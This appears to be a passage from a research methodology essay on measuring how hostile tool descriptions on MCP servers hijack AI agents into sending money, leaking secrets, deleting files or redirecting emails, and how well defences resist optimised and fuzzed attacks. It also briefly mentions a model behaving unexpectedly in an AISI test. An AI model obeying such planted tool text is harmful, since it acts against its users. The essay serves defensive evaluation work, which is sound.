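In tests by Shi, Wang and colleagues, hostile tool descriptions caused agents to send money and book hotels, and Li and colleagues measured increased costs. Researchers still need to compare several harms using the same agents and attacks, and to check that each harm occurred.

A success rate also needs to be combined with how often people encounter each kind of attack:

successful attacks per session = sum over kinds of attack of (share of sessions exposed to that kind × its success rate in those sessions)

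Suppose one attack succeeds 50% of the time but appears in one session in 100,000, while another succeeds 5% of the time but appears in one in 1,000. The weaker attack would compromise ten times as many sessions.

No published study appears to have measured the exposure half of this formula. Kraishan's registry census puts a limit on how common overtly hostile text is on servers, but not on how often people use those servers. Scanner errors also affect exposure estimates. Kraishan's scanner flagged 1.06% of servers for command injection, a flaw in code, but only 17% of the alerts Kraishan checked were correct, which lowered the estimate to 0.18%.

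### What the study should estimate

One study could make the missing comparisons and measure several harms, and smaller experiments could cover the other conditions. For each model and kind of harm, the main study should estimate two differences:

effect of the hostile text = success rate with a hostile description − success rate with a harmless edit

effect of a defence = success rate without the defence − success rate with it

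In the second calculation, the attacker should have the same budget with and without the defence and be free to adapt to it. The researchers should also measure the drawbacks of each defence for the user. Before any trials, they should publish their plan and name one main comparison, because a study with dozens of comparisons will probably produce some striking differences by chance.

Tool-selection attacks need a separate experiment, since an agent choosing between equivalent tools will sometimes pick the attacker's by chance.

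### Sampling servers, tasks and models

Researchers often test well-known servers that they can easily get working. Afsar instead drew 400 servers at random from the official registry, limited to those that run on the user's computer and come through npm, a common source of JavaScript packages. Only 48.8% started successfully, compared with 66.7% of a hand-picked set. Most of the failures were startup errors, and only 13.3% of the sample needed credentials. If 48.8% of servers start, a study that needs 121 working servers would have to draw about 250.

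A random sample would contain few popular servers. Yao and colleagues therefore took the 200 repositories with the most GitHub stars and drew 800 at random from the remaining 17,354. In the calculations, each randomly drawn repository has a weight of about 22 and each popular one a weight of 1. A study of hostile descriptions could sample the same way and report both an average across all servers and an average weighted by number of users. Weighting makes estimates less precise, so the sample sizes below are minimums.

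The researchers should draw servers first and then choose a few tools from each. Half of Afsar's working servers had eight tools or fewer, but one had 300, or 11% of all the tools found. In a random sample from a combined list of tools, about one tool in nine would come from that server.

They should also read every tool's description when choosing which tools could cause harm. Yao and colleagues checked their automatic filter against complete lists of tools from 40 repositories and found that it missed 83% of the destructive ones.

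Afsar's method doesn't cover remote servers, which made up about half the registry by August 2026. For these, the researchers could record each tool's metadata and some ordinary responses, then play them back from a local copy, so that no test calls reach someone else's service.

Each server needs ten ordinary user requests for testing and a separate set for the attack searches. Different people should write the two sets, so that an attack can't succeed just because it matches one writer's style. The main analysis should include only requests that every tested model can complete with honest descriptions. If each model had its own list of requests, differences in success rate between models could reflect the lists. But this rule favours easy tasks, so the researchers should also report results for all requests.

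The study should include the strongest available models from several developers and at least two open models. Open models let other researchers repeat the study with the same version, and defences such as MindGuard need access to a model's internal calculations. The study should search for attacks against each model separately, because Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against the model used in the search, averaged over three goals, but only 24.5% against four other models.

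### Five kinds of description

Every test request should appear with each of five versions of the same tool's description:

| Description | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clean | Shows how often the agent completes the task and how often it takes the unwanted action anyway |
| Harmless edit of equal length | Shows the effect of adding text that has no hostile aim |
| Template attack | Shows what an attacker can do without practice |
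| Optimised | Shows the effect of a search for one description that works on many requests |
| Fuzzed | Shows what a search for many different failures can find |

The harmless edit matters because extra text might distract the agent or change which tool it notices. Han cites a study by Singh and Mittal that added a neutral passage of equal length to separate the effect of a defensive prompt's content from that of its structure, and attributed 73–86% of the effect to content. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which tested improved tool descriptions, also kept the edited versions close to their original length.

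Half of the harmless edits could add information, such as the units a weather tool uses. The other half could add a legitimate instruction, such as telling the model to ask for a city when the user hasn't named one. If a defence blocks only the second half, it is probably blocking instructions in general, not just hostile ones.

The researchers should test all five versions with no defence and then with each defence in turn. Four defences would be manageable: a scanner, a check on proposed calls, information-flow control and a system that isolates tools from each other's descriptions. The developers of each defence should approve its settings beforehand, because the same scanner's results can vary widely between configurations.

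### Success against attacker queries

A query here means one run of the agent during the attacker's search. Instead of publishing a single success rate, the study should plot the rate after one, ten and 100 queries. An invented example shows why:

| Attacker's queries | ASR with defence A | ASR with defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 10 | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 31% | 12% |

A test with template attacks would favour A, but B is much better against an attacker who can practise.

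At each point on the curve, the researchers should test the best description found so far on requests the search hasn't used. Otherwise the curve would rise partly because a longer search has more chances to find a description that succeeds by luck.

Attacks that use the same number of queries can still differ in strength, because a search method may suit one defence better than another. A study can reduce this risk by running both an optimiser and a fuzzer against every defence and judging each defence by the more successful of the two. That result is still a lower bound on what a skilled attacker could do.

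### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The study should record how far each attack got:

1. The agent proposed the attacker's call.
2. The call ran.
3. The harm occurred.

Every trial must be able to reach the third stage, which many of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios could not. The check for that stage depends on the harm. Data theft succeeds if a test server receives the secret, deletion if the file is gone, and a payment attack if the money reaches the wrong account in a mock bank. An attack meant to waste resources succeeds if the task's cost passes a preset limit.

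Graders should see the user's request, the calls that ran and the final state of the test system, but not the tool description or the name of the arm. An automated grader should also pass the label-swap test. People should check a random sample of its verdicts from every arm, including apparent failures, because checking only the successes would not reveal attacks the grader missed.

The researchers should count crashes, blocked requests and unreadable outputs as separate outcomes and keep them in the main denominator. They can publish a second rate that excludes them. Following He and colleagues, they should also report how many runs met the condition a claim depends on, such as a warning appearing before the harmful call.

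### Standards for comparing fuzzers

Fuzzers for ordinary software have faced the same problems for years. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reviewed 32 papers and found a flaw in every evaluation. They then compared two fuzzers, AFL and its successor AFLFast, in experiments that took more than 50,000 hours of processor time. Their results show how easily a comparison can go wrong:

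- *Too few runs.* On one program, a single AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.
- *Stopping too early.* In another test, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, with a median of four crashes to AFL's zero. After 24 hours AFL led by 14 to eight.
- *A single starting point.* AFLFast found far more crashes than AFL when both started from an empty file, but the two were almost equal when they started from a small valid one.
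- *Counting duplicates.* The fuzzers labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine corrections to the program fixed them all.

Klees and colleagues recommend that fuzzing evaluations include a suitable baseline, several sets of starting inputs, many runs of at least 24 hours, a statistical test and graphs of progress over time. They used 30 runs themselves. *SoK* (2024), a later review of fuzzing evaluations, repeats much of this advice.

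The 24-hour rule needs adapting for agents, whose speed depends on how busy the model's provider is. Giving each fuzzer the same number of queries isn't always fair either, because one may do much more work between queries. *POZZER* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons of embedded-device fuzzers for giving each fuzzer the same number of inputs even though one was slower. For hostile descriptions, researchers could give each fuzzer the same budget for models, including the one that writes the mutations, and plot results against both spending and queries.

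Distinct failures are also harder to count, because no software fix shows that two descriptions exploit the same weakness. The researchers could count two successful descriptions on the same server as one failure if both misuse the same tool, alter the same argument and cause the same harm. A hundred rewordings that all change the recipient of an email would then count once. This rule might merge weaknesses that have different causes, so the researchers should also publish the number of successful descriptions.

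Some runs will end without finding any failure. Leaving them out would make a fuzzer look faster than it is, so the study should plot the share of all runs that have found a failure by each point in the budget. The median time to first failure is where the curve reaches 50%, if it does. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) uses a similar measure for individual bugs and advises researchers to report several statistics together.

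To compare the number of distinct failures, Klees and colleagues recommend the Mann–Whitney test, which asks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank above the other's. They also suggest a measure of how large the difference is:

A₁₂ = (pairs of runs in which fuzzer 1 found more + half the ties) ÷ all pairs

With 30 runs of each fuzzer, there are 900 pairs of runs. If fuzzer 1 found more failures in 600 pairs and tied in 60, A₁₂ would be (600 + 60/2) ÷ 900, or 0.70. A value of 0.50 would mean that neither fuzzer tends to find more failures.

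Running 30 repeats on every server would be too expensive. Testing two fuzzers and a baseline that mutates texts without feedback on only five servers, with 30 repeats and 500 queries per repeat, would already require 225,000 agent runs. The results would describe those five servers well but would be weak evidence about servers in general.

### What to record for each defence

| Measure | What to record |
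|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The rate at each attack budget, on requests the search did not use |
| Utility | The share of user tasks completed, with and without an attack |
| Safe completion | The share of attack trials in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed |
| False positives | The share of clean and harmlessly edited descriptions that the defence flags, and of legitimate calls that it blocks |
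| Delay | The median extra time per task, and the time that 95% of tasks stay within |
| Cost | The extra tokens and money per task |

The researchers should directly count the runs in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails, because multiplying utility by the share of attacks that failed can give the wrong answer. The delay should include any time spent waiting for a person.

Yao and colleagues illustrate how a defence can improve security but interrupt users more often. They calculated what would happen if applications asked for approval before every tool call unless the tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive. The share of application–tool pairs in which a destructive tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But among tools that their filter had flagged and that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs that interrupt the user would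 rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation assumes that servers label their tools honestly, but a malicious server could label a destructive tool as read-only.

### How many trials the study needs

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time without a defence, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 5%. They choose a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent trials in each arm is:

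n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, this gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 432.

Trials on the same server are not independent, because they share tools and a style of description. If each server contributes m cases and the correlation between cases on the same server is r, the researchers must multiply the sample by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

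With ten cases per server and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the study needs about 1,210 trials per arm. The table shows other choices with the same correlation:

| Cases per server | Trials per arm | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | 432 |
| 5 | 778 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,210 | 121 |
| 20 | 2,074 | 104 |

Doubling the cases per server from 10 to 20 reduces the number of servers needed by only 17 and adds 864 trials to every arm. Even with unlimited cases per server, the study would need at least 87 servers. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot study should measure it first. If it were 0.5, the study would need 2,376 trials per arm at 10 cases per server.

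These figures assume that each arm uses different servers. Testing the same requests in every arm should make the comparison more precise, so 1,210 is probably more than one comparison needs. To draw firm conclusions about all four defences, the researchers could test each at a stricter significance level of 1.25%, which would raise the number to about 1,720.

Two other aims need larger samples. Detecting a fall in attack success from 2% to 1%, closer to the rates for the most resistant models, would take about 6,500 trials per arm with the same clustering. Detecting a fall in utility from 80% to 75% would take about 3,055. A study with 1,210 trials per arm could therefore show that a defence halves attack success but miss a five-point loss of utility.

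The full design is large but feasible. For one model with four defences, it would need about 54,000 test runs, plus 121,000 more for searches of 100 queries each. The total, about 175,000, is 18 times the number of trials in Shaikh and Montaruli's main experiment. At an assumed two cents per run, it would cost about $3,500 per model. Researchers could reduce the cost by testing fewer defences, but using fewer servers would make the results less reliable.

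### What zero successes can rule out

Shaikh and Montaruli's attack using invisible characters failed in all 209 trials. If the trials were independent, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/209) ≈ 1.4%

But the researchers tested a single attack scenario on 18 models in 12 software set-ups. The limit depends on what the reader wants to generalise about:

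| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 209 | 1.4% |
| Model | 18 | 15% |
| Attack scenario | 1 | 95% |

The result is good evidence that this attack rarely works on these models. It says almost nothing about other attacks that use invisible characters.

Even a 1.4% success rate could matter over many requests. If each request had an independent 1.4% chance of triggering the attack, the chance of at least one success in 100 requests would be about 76%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take 2,995 independent trials without a success. *MCPXKIT* ran each attack ten times. If an attack failed in all ten runs, a success rate of up to 26% would still be possible at the same confidence level.

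### Changed descriptions, long sessions and approval

Adding these conditions to every arm would multiply the size of the main study, so they are better suited to smaller experiments.

The researchers could test changed descriptions by having a user approve a harmless tool, then switching its description after several requests. One group of agents would receive a hostile version and another an ordinary update of the kind that *MCPEvol-Bench* catalogues. A third would have the hostile version from the start. Comparing the groups would show whether a hostile description is more effective when it is introduced late, and whether the application warns about hostile changes more often than ordinary ones. A defence that checks only descriptions would still miss changes in a tool's behaviour. Chen and colleagues kept the software versions of 59 real tools constant and found that seven still changed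 their responses over eleven weeks.

To test long sessions, researchers could have agents handle 20 requests in a row while connected to one, five or 20 servers. They should record which request first triggers the attack. They should also run the same sessions with clean descriptions, since an agent may make more mistakes as its context fills up, even without an attack.

An experiment on approval could show participants calls recorded in the main study, using the same screens as popular applications. Most of the calls should be legitimate, so that participants don't expect an attack every few minutes. Some of the hostile calls should differ from what the user wanted in only one argument, such as the recipient of an email.

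Such an experiment needs many participants. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which tested a new way of granting permissions, had 16. Yan's 113 participants were enough to find a difference of 20 percentage points between two approval systems, but the margin of error was 12 points. Halving that margin would take about 450 participants.

### Safe testing and what to withhold

The agents, servers and tools should run in isolated containers that the researchers reset after every trial. Shaikh and Montaruli put their logging server in a container, but ran the agents and MCP servers directly on the host computer. That may be acceptable for servers the researchers wrote themselves, but a random sample from a public registry could include malicious or badly written code.

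The test network should block all outside traffic except the connection to the model, which should go through a controlled gateway. This protects other people if an agent behaves unexpectedly, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Every password, customer record and bank account should be synthetic. Each trial should have its own secret, so that researchers can trace a leak to the trial that caused it. The secrets should look ordinary, so that they don't reveal the attack.

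When they publish, the researchers should release the sampling code, user requests, clean descriptions, harmless edits, graders and the outcome of every trial. Afsar published the outcome for each of the 400 servers sampled, which lets others recalculate the totals. When a result reveals a weakness in a real server, it is safer to do as Kraishan did and replace the servers' names with codes and shorten the evidence, so that the data can't serve as a list of targets. Kraishan also reported login details that seemed to be in use and left those entries out of the public data.

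Shaikh and Montaruli released all 45 of their attack scenarios, which is easier to justify for attacks that extend published techniques and send data only to a test server. Releasing optimised and fuzzed descriptions is riskier because they could work against current products immediately. The study's researchers should withhold those descriptions and any search code tuned to a particular defence, and share them privately with the affected developers and with researchers who need to check the results. They could publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld description so that anyone who later receives the text can confirm that the study tested it.
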